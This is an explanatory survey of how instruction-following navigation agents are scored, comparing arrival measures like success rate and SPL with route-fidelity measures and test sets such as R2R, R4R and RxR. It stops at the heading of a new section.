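# Scoring instruction-following navigation by the route taken or by the goal reached

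## The task, the reference path and the two questions a score can ask

Vision-and-language navigation is a research task in which a computer-controlled agent, usually a simulated robot, follows directions written in ordinary language through a place it has not visited. The agent has the instruction, its current view and a small set of moves, but no coordinates for its destination. One instruction from the best-known indoor benchmark tells the agent to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, and ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall."

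An episode is one attempt at one instruction. The agent starts at a given spot, facing a given way, and receives the whole instruction and an image of its surroundings. It picks a move, the simulator carries it out and returns a new image, and this repeats until the agent chooses a stop action or runs out of steps. The stop action matters a good deal for scoring. Some earlier navigation studies ended an episode as soon as the agent came near the goal, so an agent that wandered past its destination by luck could not be told apart from one that recognised it. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, by a working group on navigation research (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), advised against this and recommended that the agent declare when it has finished.

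### Room-to-Room and its navigation graph

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Room-to-Room benchmark, or R2R. It is built on Matterport3D, an existing collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs from 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. The agent can stand only where a photograph was taken. These positions, called viewpoints, are on average 2.25 metres from their neighbours, and the agent moves by jumping from one to the next.

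The viewpoints and the permitted hops form the navigation graph. To build one for each building, the R2R team checked the straight lines between viewpoints for obstacles, using a 3D model of the interior. They removed every link longer than 5 metres and then checked the graphs by hand, because the model lacked some obstacles, such as windows and mirrors. An average graph has 117 viewpoints, each linked to about four others.

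To create the routes, the team sampled pairs of start and goal viewpoints, mostly in different rooms, and took the shortest path between them in the graph. They discarded paths under 5 metres and paths with fewer than four or more than six hops, which left 7,189 paths averaging 10 metres. Using only shortest paths later complicated the study of route-following. Paid workers viewed each path in an interactive 3D display and wrote three sets of directions for it, for a total of 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. The instructions vary widely in detail. For a path from one office to another, one worker ended with "Go into the first room on your left", while another described the walk down the hallway and gave the number on the office door.

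The reference path is the sequence of viewpoints that the dataset stores with an instruction, and the agent path is the sequence of positions that the agent visits. Both normally begin at the same point. Every measure of performance compares the two paths, either along their whole length or only at their ends. The reference path is a stand-in for the instruction. It records the route the worker was looking at while writing the instruction, but a loosely worded instruction may fit other routes equally well.

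### What counts as arriving

An agent that stops one step short of the moose antlers has surely done what the writer wanted, so benchmarks allow a margin. In R2R, an episode succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal. Anderson and colleagues chose this threshold because it allows an error of roughly one viewpoint and is still well below 5 metres. Every episode starts at least 5 metres from the goal, so an agent cannot succeed by standing still.

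Other benchmarks use different thresholds for success. The 2018 working group suggested twice the width of the agent's body as a default, which comes to 0.4 metres for the simulated robot in its own test scenarios. In Touchdown, a navigation dataset built from street photographs of New York, Chen, Suhr and colleagues (2018) accept the goal panorama or any panorama next to it. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a success rate.

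The distance here is walking distance. Suppose an agent that should stop beside a bed stops in the bathroom next door, one metre from the bed through the wall but eight metres away on foot through the two doors. A straight-line measurement would put it within the 3-metre threshold. For this reason, the working group recommended using the length of the shortest walkable path. R2R's error measure already did this by adding up the hops along the shortest path in the navigation graph.

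The R2R team also paid people to follow instructions from the test set in the simulator. These people stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 86.4% of episodes, and the team's neural network did so in 20.4%. Systems have improved greatly since then. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best success rates on established benchmarks, which also measure arrival, are above 85% in simulated buildings new to the agent.

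### The continuous version of the task

Hopping between viewpoints is a poor model of how a robot moves. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) identified three assumptions that come with the graph: the agent knows in advance which spots it can reach from where it stands, it crosses several metres in one action without bumping into anything, and it always knows its exact position and heading.

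To remove these assumptions, the R2R routes were moved from a graph into a simulator with continuous space. The agent can go forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop, and it can get stuck on furniture. An average route takes about 56 actions, compared with four to six hops in the graph version.

Krantz and colleagues converted the R2R routes by finding a spot on the floor for each viewpoint and running a path planner from each spot to the next. They kept the 77% of routes that proved walkable. Most of the others crossed a break in the scanned model, such as a hole in the reconstruction or a place where someone had moved a chair between photographs. Researchers usually call the converted dataset R2R-CE, for "continuous environments".

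The graph had been making the task easier. In the continuous version, an agent that ignored both words and images walked about the length of an average route in a random direction, then stopped. It succeeded in about 3% of episodes in new buildings, while a similar agent on the R2R graph succeeded in 16.3%. Krantz and colleagues caution that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large, probably because the graph's links are all walkable and keep even a blind agent moving along corridors and through doorways.

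The definitions of the goal and the threshold carry over to the new setting, but the agent path becomes a sequence of dozens of closely spaced positions, few of which will coincide exactly with a point on the reference path. A measure that only checks whether two paths pass through identical points is therefore of little use, though one that uses the distance between points still works.

### Did it arrive, and did it go as it was told?

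Comparing the agent's path with the reference path can show whether the agent arrived and whether it took the route the instruction described. Arrival depends on the last point of each path, while path fidelity, which is how closely the agent's path matches the whole reference path, depends on every point. An agent can do well on one and poorly on the other, for example by reaching the right room through the wrong corridor or by following the right corridor but stopping too soon.

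The R2R team scored only arrival because many instructions do not specify the path. That is a fair point about an instruction such as the one that merely names the first room on the left. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) argued that the route matters too, because a physical robot that departs from the described route may pass through places where it is unwelcome or in danger, even if it reaches its destination. They also argued that if a benchmark gives full marks to any agent that reaches the goal, its scores do not show how much the agent's understanding of the language contributed.

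Two surveys still classify R2R differently. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Language Navigation*, sort tasks by what the instruction contains. Goal-oriented instructions name a destination and leave the route to the agent, while route-oriented instructions describe the route in detail. They place R2R and Touchdown among the route-oriented tasks. Wang and colleagues, writing five years later, list R2R as a task whose goal is a point. For both graph and continuous versions, they define the agent's objective as maximising the chance that it ends within the threshold distance of the target, regardless of route. Both descriptions of R2R are accurate. The problem is that its instructions mostly describe routes, while its standard criterion for success considers only endpoints.

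Researchers spent about two years building measures to close this gap:

- Success rate (SR), the share of episodes in which the agent stops within the threshold, came with R2R itself.
- In July 2018 the working group proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), which also takes account of how far the agent walked to get there.
- In November 2018 Chen and colleagues introduced success weighted by edit distance (SED) with Touchdown. They designed it for graphs "where a specific correct path exists", and it compares the agent's sequence of moves with the correct one.
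- In 2019 Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS), which gives credit for passing near each point of the reference path. They published it together with Room-for-Room (R4R), a dataset of longer and more winding routes.
- In July 2019 Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, added nDTW, which matches the points of the two paths in order, and SDTW, which counts that score only when the agent also arrives.

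The newer measures supplemented the older ones. *Retouchdown* (2020), a re-release of the Touchdown street data, reports SED, nDTW and SDTW together. A few months later, Krantz and colleagues kept SR and SPL as their primary measures and used nDTW to describe the shape of the paths. The routes also changed, with *Room-Across-Room* (2020) introducing 16,500 new ones, partly to counter known biases in the earlier datasets.

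### Four agents in one hall

A small example makes the differences between these measures easier to follow. Picture a large open hall with nothing in the way, so that walking distance and straight-line distance are the same. Positions are in metres, with the first number running to the right and the second running ahead. The agent starts at (0,0), facing ahead. A clock stands at (0,6), a statue at (6,6) and a bench at (6,0), and a row of windows runs between the clock and the statue. The instruction reads:

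*Walk ahead to the clock. Turn right and follow the windows to the statue. Turn right again, come back down the hall and stop at the bench.*

The reference path is therefore (0,0), (0,6), (6,6), (6,0). It is 18 metres long, although the bench is only 6 metres from the start. The success threshold is 3 metres. Each path consists only of the points listed for it. The 6-metre gaps between points are wider than an R2R graph would allow, but they keep the arithmetic short.

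Four agents attempt the instruction.

| Agent | Points visited, in order | Distance walked | Distance from the bench at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | (0,0), (6,0) | 6 m | 0 m |
| Early-stopping agent | (0,0), (0,6), (6,6), (6,4) | 14 m | 4 m |
| Exact follower | (0,0), (0,6), (6,6), (6,0) | 18 m | 0 m |
| Recovering agent | (0,0), (0,-6), (0,0), (0,6), (6,6), (6,0) | 30 m | 0 m |

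The shortcut agent turns right at once and walks straight to the bench, passing neither the clock nor the statue. The early-stopping agent follows the instructions in order but stops 4 metres short of the bench, outside the threshold. The recovering agent sets off in the wrong direction, turns round after 6 metres, returns to the start and then walks the whole route correctly.

Ranking the four from best to worst is useful before any formula appears. Ilharco and colleagues asked human raters a similar question. The raters saw a reference path and several alternatives, and ranked the alternatives by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to take the reference path.

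The answer is likely to depend on why someone gave the instruction. A visitor who wants to sit down may well rank the shortcut agent first, ahead even of the exact follower, and will be dissatisfied with an agent that stops 4 metres from the bench. But if the floor between the start and the bench is wet, and the speaker described the long way round to avoid it, the shortcut agent has done what the instruction was meant to prevent and drops to last place. The early-stopping agent stayed on dry floor throughout. The recovering agent reached the bench, but first it crossed part of the hall without being told it was safe, and sensible people could disagree about whether that is worse than stopping short.

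## Scoring arrival with success rate and path-length-weighted success

The oldest measures of navigation, SPL among them, suit the visitor who only wants to sit down.

### Navigation error, success and oracle success

Navigation error (NE) is the walking distance between the point where the agent stops and the goal. In the R2R test buildings, the first neural network that Anderson and colleagues trained averaged a navigation error of 7.85 metres, compared with 1.61 metres for people. The average starting point was 9.93 metres from the goal, so the network finished about 2 metres closer on average than it began.

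An average error can hide a lot. An agent that arrives exactly in half of its episodes and gets badly lost in the other half may have the same average as one that always stops in the next room. Success rate avoids this by asking a yes-or-no question of each episode:

S = 1 if NE is below the success threshold, and 0 otherwise

SR = the average of S over all episodes

Oracle success rate (OSR) counts an episode as successful if any point on the agent's path lay within the threshold, as though an oracle had told the agent when to stop. An agent that walks the whole route in the example hall and then continues 6 metres past the bench fails under the ordinary success criterion but succeeds under the oracle one. The R2R team reported both rates to separate finding the goal from recognising it. In buildings seen during training, their network had a success rate of 38.6% and an OSR of 52.9%, so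 in about one episode in seven it came within the threshold but stopped outside it. Wang and colleagues still take a large gap between the two rates as a sign that an agent has trouble learning when to stop.

### Why path length came in

None of these three measures accounts for the distance walked. An agent that looked into every room, then went back to the most likely one and stopped, could match the success rate of an agent that went straight to the goal.

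*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) shows how much an agent can gain by searching in this way. The system has one neural network that proposes routes and another, the "speaker", that estimates how well the instruction describes each route. When the system took the first network's top-ranked action at every step, it succeeded in 35.08% of R2R test episodes and walked 14.82 metres on average. When it gathered candidate routes and used the speaker's estimates to help choose among them, success rose to 53.49%, then the best result on the public leaderboard.

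The leaderboard's rules did not allow an agent to teleport between candidates, so it had to walk a little way along one route, return to the fork and try another, recording every step. The recorded paths averaged 1,257 metres per instruction, for destinations about 10 metres away. The success rate did not change, because the agent still stopped in the same places. Oracle success rose from 63.9% to 96.0%, because the recorded path now included everywhere the agent had searched. A high oracle success rate can therefore mean that an agent has trouble stopping at the goal, or only that it searched most of the environment.

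The 2018 working group of Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the primary measure of navigation performance:

SPL = the average over all episodes of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the shortest walkable path from the start to the goal, and p is the length of the path the agent took. A failed episode scores 0. A successful one scores 1 if the agent walked no further than necessary, 0.5 if it walked twice as far, and so on. The denominator is the larger of p and ℓ because an agent may stop within the threshold but short of the goal, and so walk less than ℓ. Dividing by p alone could then give a score above 1.

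SPL penalizes wide search heavily, though the working group's paper does not mention this kind of search. The paper's stated aim was to compare agents by a single number that reflects both success and efficiency. *The Regretful Agent* (2019) lists the test results of two systems with and without beam search, which keeps several candidate routes open and picks one at the end.

| System | Success rate | Average distance walked | SPL |
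|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, no search | 35% | 15 m | 0.28 |
| Speaker-Follower, beam search | 53% | 1,257 m | 0.01 |
| Self-Monitoring, no search | 43% | 17 m | 0.32 |
| Self-Monitoring, beam search | 61% | 373 m | 0.02 |

Years later the two measures still produced different rankings. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) reproduces the R2R leaderboard from July 2023. Four of the six best systems by success rate used beam search, and those four succeeded in 74% to 78% of episodes but had an SPL of 0.01. The best system had a success rate of 80% and an SPL of 0.70 in a single run, and people reached 86% and 0.76. The human score is a useful reference point because even people who understand the directions lose about a tenth of their credit to detours.

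*Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* (2019) states that SPL "generally fails" for beam-search models because they all score between 0.01 and 0.02. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to compare how well systems choose among candidate routes. But a score near zero seems about right for anyone who has to wait while a robot walks a kilometre to a room 10 metres away.

However, SPL counts only the distance an agent covers during the test episode, not any it covers while exploring the building beforehand. *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* also tests an agent that explores first, and argues that this resembles a household robot such as a vacuum cleaner, which mostly works in a home it knows. The working group had asked researchers to measure and report any such prior exposure separately.

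Because SPL combines success and path efficiency in one number, it can also give very different agents the same score. An agent that takes the shortest path when it succeeds but fails half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. Most people would prefer the second agent. SPL is much easier to interpret when the success rate is reported with it.

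### The four agents scored

The bench is 6 metres from the start in a straight line, so ℓ is 6 for all four agents in the hall.

| Agent | Navigation error | Success | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Early-stopping agent | 4 m | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Exact follower | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| Recovering agent | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 6/30 = 0.20 |

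The agent that followed the instruction exactly scores a third as much as the agent that ignored most of it, because SPL uses only the last point of the reference path, once to decide success and once to find the shortest distance from the start. The clock and the statue are not part of the calculation. The reference path is 18 metres long, but the shortest path to the goal is 6 metres, so any agent that follows the reference path to its end can score no more than 0.33.

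Suppose a fifth agent sets off in the wrong direction, turns round after 6 metres, returns to the start and then walks straight to the bench without passing the clock or the statue. It has covered 18 metres, and its SPL is also 0.33. The formula treats a detour the speaker requested the same as one the agent made by mistake.

The exact follower could raise its score by doing slightly less than it was told. If it stopped 2 metres before the bench, still within the threshold, it would walk 16 metres and have an SPL of 0.38.

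Jain and colleagues make the same criticism using a winding route in a scanned building. An agent that heads directly for the goal has an SPL of 1.0, while one that stays close to the described route has 0.17. The problem is hard to see on the original R2R routes because every reference path is the shortest path, so an agent that follows it exactly scores 1.00.

SPL's treatment of the recovering agent is easier to defend. The agent walked 12 metres that the instruction didn't call for, and its score falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Some penalty for backtracking seems fair, and a moderate one leaves room for agents that correct themselves. *Tactical Rewind* (2019) describes how earlier systems had to choose between short, often incorrect paths and very long paths with high success, and proposes an agent that can step back when its current route looks poor. A single step back adds a few metres to the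 path, while a full beam search adds hundreds.

Some benchmarks use a different length in the formula. In its results on ALFRED, a benchmark in which agents carry out household tasks from written instructions, *LACMA* (2023) replaces the shortest distance with the length of the demonstrated path. With the hall's 18-metre demonstrated path, the exact follower's score would rise to 1.00 and the recovering agent's to 0.60. The shortcut agent would still score 1.00, since walking less than the demonstrated distance doesn't lower the score. This version no longer lowers an agent's score for following a long demonstrated route, but it still doesn't measure whether the agent followed it. Because *LACMA* attributes its formula to the 2018 working group, readers should check which length a path-weighted score uses.

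### Faults that have nothing to do with the route

SPL also has weaknesses in tasks where the route doesn't matter. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes several that specialists knew about but had not widely publicised. The paper covers object-goal navigation, in which an agent receives only the name of an object, such as "chair", and must find one in an unfamiliar building.

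All failures score 0, whether the agent travels 30 metres and stops just outside the threshold or never moves. In the hall, the early-stopping agent followed three quarters of the route and still scores 0. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal. If it were 5 metres instead of 3, the early-stopping agent would succeed with an SPL of 6/14, or 0.43, and score higher than the exact follower. The working group had suggested that researchers also report SPL over a range of thresholds, which would reveal such jumps.

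The yes-or-no success term also makes the average noisy. Batra and colleagues imagine an agent that takes almost the same path in every episode, while small errors in its movements decide whether it stops just inside the threshold or just outside. Its behaviour hardly changes, but each episode scores either 0 or some fixed value c. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the variance of its average score over N independent episodes is:

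c² × q × (1 − q) / N

Batra and colleagues' formula leaves out the division by N, so it gives the variance for one episode and overstates it for an average. Their underlying concern is still sound. With c at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the standard deviation over 50 episodes is 0.064, and two equally good agents could easily finish 0.09 apart by luck. *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2025), for example, reports averages over 50 episodes because running its large vision-language model on every camera frame is expensive. With about 2,300 independent episodes, roughly the number of instructions in R2R's validation set for new buildings, the standard deviation would drop below 0.01. Success rate is also noisy when averaged over few episodes.

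SPL counts only distance, so an agent can turn a full circle before every step to get a panoramic view without lowering its score. In R2R-CE, one full circle takes 24 actions, nearly half as many as an average route takes. Batra and colleagues see an advantage in using distance because it allows comparisons between robots with different sets of moves, but they mention the number of actions or the energy used as alternatives.

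Finally, the same detour lowers SPL more on a short route than on a long one. An unnecessary 3 metres reduces the score to 0.63 on a 5-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 30-metre route. Distances to the target in one of the 2020 object-navigation challenges ranged from 1 to 30 metres, so a dataset's mix of short and long routes can change an agent's score even if its ability stays the same. Batra and colleagues concluded that SPL should not be used to compare results across datasets, or across parts of one dataset with very different route lengths. They still kept it as their measure and left others to find a replacement.

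### Weighting success by time

The following year, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) proposed a replacement in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, pointing out that the shortest path is often not the fastest. Many simulated agents must stop to turn, while many real robots can follow a curve without stopping. A curve is slightly longer than a path with sharp corners, so the robot gets a lower SPL score even when it arrives sooner.

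Their measure, SCT, has the same form as SPL with time in place of distance:

SCT = the average over all episodes of S × T / max(C, T)

C is the time the agent took, and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same way of moving could have reached the goal. Pauses and turns on the spot now lower the agent's score.

Yokoyama and colleagues trained some agents that could curve and others that had to stop to turn, all with the same top speeds. On the simulated episodes that every agent completed, the curving agents scored 0.88 to 0.94 on SCT, while the others scored about 0.72. The curving agents scored lower on SPL, at 0.90 to 0.92 against 0.95. Results were similar in 12 runs on two routes with a wheeled robot in a real apartment. The curving agent reached the goal in 48 seconds on average and the other in 74, but the slower agent had a slightly higher SPL (0.91 against 0.89). Twelve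 runs are few, but a 26-second difference is large enough to take seriously.

SCT is harder to compute. Simulators can usually supply the shortest path, but the shortest time depends on how quickly a particular robot accelerates, drives and turns. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a planning algorithm to estimate it.

SCT also penalises the exact follower, because it measures time, like distance, against the best way to reach the last point. Suppose an agent moves at 0.25 metres per second, turns at 10 degrees per second and has to stop to turn, as in the main simulated experiments. The shortcut agent takes 9 seconds to turn towards the bench and 24 to reach it, 33 in total. The exact follower takes 72 seconds to walk the route and 18 to turn, 90 in total. Its SCT is therefore 33/90, or 0.37, while the shortcut agent's is 1.00.

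### Tasks that name a target and no route

These results are a problem for SPL only when the speaker cares about the route. Asking a robot to find a chair, for example, doesn't specify a route or call for any travel beyond the shortest path. Jain and colleagues criticise SPL as a measure of instruction-following but call it ideally suited to judging whether an agent reached its destination.

To calculate SPL in object-goal navigation, Batra and colleagues measure the shortest path to the nearest object of the right kind. An agent that starts beside one chair but stops at another on the far side of the building has succeeded, because it found a chair, but its SPL is low because it walked much farther than necessary. *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* also uses success rate and SPL as its main measures, with a success threshold of 1 metre.

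A perfect SPL score is not a realistic target. The shortest path is the one somebody with a map would take, but an agent in an unfamiliar building has to search for its goal first. The working group called SPL "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good result in a reasonably complex new building.

R2R is a less clear case. Anderson and colleagues asked the workers who wrote its instructions for directions that would let a robot find the goal, and told them that following the marked path exactly was not necessary. But many described the path in detail anyway. A person who later gives a robot similar directions may have a reason for each turn, as the speaker with the wet floor did.

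## Choosing test routes on which arriving and following come apart

Suppose the speaker in the example hall had said only "Turn right and walk to the bench." The reference path would run straight from (0,0) to (6,0), and the shortcut agent would follow it exactly. It would get full marks on any measure of arrival or path fidelity, and we couldn't tell from the score whether it had used the instruction or just headed for the bench. The choice of test routes therefore matters as much as the formula, because a fidelity measure adds information only on routes where following the instruction and heading for the goal produce different paths.

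### The shortest-path problem in R2R

R2R has no routes that distinguish following the instructions from reaching the goal, because Anderson and colleagues used the shortest path between each start and goal as the reference path. In the validation set of new buildings, the reference paths and the shortest paths both average 9.50 metres. An agent that finds the goal and takes the shortest path there will reproduce the reference path, except in the rare cases where two paths tie for shortest. It could do this by, for example, recognising the bedroom named at the end of an instruction without having understood the middle.

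This makes even very good results hard to interpret. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the continuous version of the task, without training it for navigation. Over three runs, the median nDTW of its successful paths was between 90.3% and 91.0%, and only 22 of the 244 successes scored below 50%. The model may well have followed the directions closely, but an agent that used only the description of the destination and found a direct way there would have scored similarly.

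### Joining routes to make Room-for-Room

Jain and colleagues found a cheap way to get indirect routes. Many R2R paths end where others begin, so the team joined them in pairs to make R4R, without collecting any new instructions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an R2R path A and find a path B that starts within a set distance of A's end.
2. If the two points differ, insert C, the shortest path from the end of A to the start of B. If they coincide, C is empty.
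3. Store A, C and B, in that order, as one reference path.
4. Pair every instruction for A with every instruction for B, with A's words first. Three instructions for each path give nine for the joined route.

Each half is still a shortest path, but the whole route often isn't. Path A might lead from a bedroom down a hall to the kitchen, and path B from the kitchen back up the hall to a bathroom beside the bedroom. The averages for the validation sets in new buildings show the effect.

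| Dataset | Mean length of reference path | Mean direct distance from start to goal |
|---|---|---|
| R2R | 9.50 m | 9.50 m |
| R4R | 20.2 m | 10.1 m |

An agent that follows an average R4R route perfectly has an SPL of 10.1/20.2, or 0.50, while one that goes directly to the goal scores 1.00. The average SPL for perfect following may differ somewhat from 0.50, because SPL averages the ratios for individual routes and the table gives only average lengths.

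On R4R, a fidelity measure can therefore distinguish agents that follow the route from agents that only reach the goal. Jain and colleagues trained one agent to reach goals and another to both reach goals and follow routes. The two looked much alike on R2R but clearly different on R4R.

### What the joining costs

The joined instructions can be odd. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the first half ends with "Go out the door and wait" and the second begins with "Turn around and enter the bedroom." A person who heard this as a single set of directions might reasonably stop at the door. If the route includes a connecting stretch C, the instructions don't describe it. The writer of the second half also assumed the agent would start out facing a particular way, so "turn around" may be wrong for an agent arriving along path A.

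The joined routes can also be unnatural. The joining rule allows B to retrace much of A, but people rarely send someone down a hall and straight back without a reason. The rule also sets no minimum distance between the start and the final goal, whereas R2R requires at least 5 metres. If a joined route ends within 3 metres of its start, an agent can succeed by standing still. This is probably one reason random walks succeed in 13.8% of R4R episodes in new buildings, compared with 5.2% on R2R, although the R4R walks were also longer.

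A less visible weakness of R4R is that it reuses the same material many times. Its validation set for new buildings has 45,162 instructions, nine for each of 5,018 routes, and all of those routes are built from 783 R2R paths in 11 buildings. On average, each R2R path appears in about 13 joined routes, and each original instruction appears about 38 times. An agent that misreads one R2R instruction may therefore fail dozens of episodes for the same reason. Because the episodes are far from independent, their average score is less certain than an average over 45,162 independent episodes would be.

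The validation set for buildings seen in training has the opposite problem, with only 1,035 instructions for 115 routes. R2R supplies about six validation paths for each of these buildings, compared with about 71 for each new building, which leaves far fewer pairs of paths that meet end to end.

In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to test whether agents trained on short routes could handle long ones. They joined three R2R paths at a time for Room-6-Room and four for Room-8-Room, allowing gaps of up to half a metre. The instructions average 91 and 122 words respectively, compared with 58 in R4R. Longer chains give a goal-seeking agent more chances to leave the route, but they also have more joins, and each join can have the same faults.

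### Room-Across-Room

*Room-Across-Room* (RxR) starts again with new routes and instructions, and sets four requirements for the routes. Their lengths should vary widely, so that an agent cannot rely on a typical length. They may approach the goal indirectly. They should be natural for people to describe and follow, which rules out loops and constant changes of direction. Together, they should cover each building evenly.

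To meet the first three requirements, the team planned each route by room before choosing viewpoints. They listed sequences of up to five rooms, on no more than two floors, that never entered the same room twice. They then picked one random viewpoint in the first room and one in the last, and found the shortest path between them that kept to the sequence. The sequence did not have to be the quickest way between those rooms, so a route might go through the dining room even though the hallway would be quicker.

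The team then selected routes from this pool one at a time, always taking the one with the lowest value of:

d / L + the average number of times that routes already selected had used its viewpoints

Here d is the shortest distance from the route's start to its goal, and L is the route's length. The first term equals 1 for a shortest path and is smaller for an indirect one, so it favours detours. The second favours parts of the building that earlier selections had covered little. The team excluded routes over 40 metres and allowed at most 500 routes per building.

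This produced 16,522 routes averaging 14.9 metres and eight hops, compared with 9.4 metres and five hops in R2R. Of the new routes, 44.5% are not the shortest path to their goal, and the average route is 27.4% longer than the shortest one. A perfect follower would therefore have an SPL of roughly 1/1.274, or 0.78.

The shortest-path bias is weaker in RxR, but more than half of the routes are still shortest paths, and on those the shortcut agent and the exact follower take the same route. The ban on repeated rooms is probably part of the reason. In a building where the rooms form no loops, the only route between two rooms that doesn't enter any room twice is the shortest one. R4R separates the two kinds of behaviour more widely, but its routes are ones a speaker is less likely to ask for.

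RxR's instructions also differ from R2R's. Native speakers of English, Hindi and Telugu wrote the 126,069 instructions, about a third in each language, instead of translating them. They average 78 words, compared with 29 in R2R. The RxR team asked for directions that would keep a follower on the path as well as lead them to the goal, while R2R's writers were told that the exact path didn't matter. This makes it easier to justify penalizing an agent for leaving the reference path in RxR.

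The wording reflects this difference. In instructions for 25 paths from the two datasets, the team looked for statements that let a follower check their position, such as "you are in the balcony area". The samples were small, but these statements appeared in 8% of the R2R sample and in 68% to 84% of the RxR samples, depending on the language group.

RxR also links each word of an instruction to a place on the route. The annotators, called guides, spoke their directions while moving along the route in a simulator, which logged the position and direction of their virtual camera. Each guide then transcribed the recording, and speech-recognition software supplied the timing of the words. Researchers can therefore find the words a guide was speaking at the point where an agent left the route.

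A second annotator then tried to follow each recording, and the RxR team used the result to check the instruction's quality. The attempt counted as a success if the annotator stopped within 3 metres of the end, whichever path they took. The check shows that people can reach the goal from the instruction, but not that the instruction identifies only one route.

Three simple agents that ignore the instructions show how much the new routes changed. Each stops after the average number of hops in the training routes, five for R2R and eight for RxR.

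| Agent | Success, R2R | Success, RxR | nDTW, R2R | nDTW, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5.1% | 8.8% | 27.6% | 18.2% |
| Random direction, then straight on | 8.2% | 8.0% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Correct first step, then straight on | 27.2% | 13.7% | 52.6% | 25.9% |

The last agent copies its first move from the reference path. With only that help, it succeeds in more than a quarter of R2R episodes in new buildings and gets over half the maximum score for path fidelity. The R2R team's first neural network, which had the instructions, succeeded less often, though it was tested on a different set of new buildings. On RxR, walking straight on scores about half as well on both measures. However, the random walk succeeds more often on RxR than on R2R, so the newer routes are not harder in every respect.

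Because many RxR routes are indirect, the RxR team recommended nDTW and SDTW as the main measures. Other researchers have followed this recommendation. In *PRET*, for example, Lu, Meng and Zheng (2024) report SPL for R2R, but nDTW and SDTW for RxR. Their stated reason is that RxR's paths are not the shortest possible, though this is true of fewer than half of them.

### What an agent can guess from a map

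When routes follow a regular pattern, an agent can work out much of its path without using the instructions. In *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021) studied how much an agent could gain from knowing what kind of route to expect. They call this knowledge a route prior.

An agent in R2R can assume that every route is a shortest path. If it also has a map of the building, choosing a destination determines the whole route. The agent then only has to choose among the building's viewpoints, which number 117 on average. Each viewpoint has 4.1 neighbours on average, so an agent that picks one hop at a time has between 4.1⁴ and 4.1⁶ possible routes, or about 283 to 4,750. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to score how well the shortest path to each viewpoint matched the instruction, then sent the agent along the best one.

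Agents on R2R normally have no map, so in the main experiments an older agent first explored up to 40 viewpoints to build a partial one. When the older agent also chose the final route, it succeeded in 39% of episodes in new buildings. When the new network chose among shortest paths on the partial map, success rose to 73%. Not all of this gain comes from the shortest-path prior, since the network that scores the routes also changed. Including exploration, the agent walked 625 metres per test instruction and had an SPL of 0.01.

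The agent still needs the instruction to choose a destination, but once it has chosen correctly, the prior supplies the rest of the reference path. A high fidelity score on R2R then follows from finding the right endpoint and adds no evidence that the agent understood how to get there.

R4R and RxR routes are indirect, but by one measure they are almost as predictable between turning points as R2R routes. Zhou and colleagues split each training route into consecutive shortest paths, each as long as possible, and divided the number of paths by the number of hops. The average was 0.21 for R4R and 0.25 for RxR, compared with 0.79 for random routes in the same buildings. An R2R route is a single shortest path of four to six hops, so its value is between 0.17 and 0.25.

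The hall has the same structure. An agent that knows it must pass the clock and then the statue on its way to the bench can complete the route by walking straight from each landmark to the next. The phrase "follow the windows" adds nothing, because the windows lie along the direct way from the clock to the statue. An agent could therefore get a high fidelity score by finding the landmarks in order, without understanding that phrase.

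Zhou and colleagues argue that this is more than a flaw in the datasets, because people giving directions usually choose a short route, or name a few places to pass and expect the listener to go directly between them. That seems right for most everyday directions, but a test of whether an agent can keep to the far side of a wet floor also needs routes that are indirect between landmarks.

### Checking a route set

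A few checks will show whether a set of test routes can separate arriving from following:

- Compare the length of each reference path with the shortest distance from its start to its goal, and count how many are equal. All of them are in R2R, and 55.5% are in RxR. Separate results for the indirect routes are more informative than an average over both kinds.
- Score an agent that knows the goal's position and walks directly to it. If its path fidelity is close to that of an exact follower, the routes cannot tell the two apart. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a benchmark for finding a goal rather than following a described route, includes a baseline of this kind.
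- Run agents that receive no instruction, including one that mostly goes straight. *Lost on Campus* also does this, with a random agent and another that moves forward at least half the time.
- Look for goals close to the start. Any route whose goal is within the success threshold rewards an agent that never moves.
- Find out what the instruction writers were asked to do, and whether one person described the whole route. If the writers were free to ignore the path, a departure from it may not be a mistake.
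- Count distinct routes and buildings as well as instructions.
- Make sure that the agent can reach every goal. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) reports that 99 of the 3,669 RxR-CE validation episodes in new buildings have a start and goal on disconnected parts of the simulator's floor map. All 99 are in one building, and SPL is undefined for them because no walkable path exists. Two studies that treat these episodes differently will not have quite the same test set.

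## Scoring how much of the route was covered

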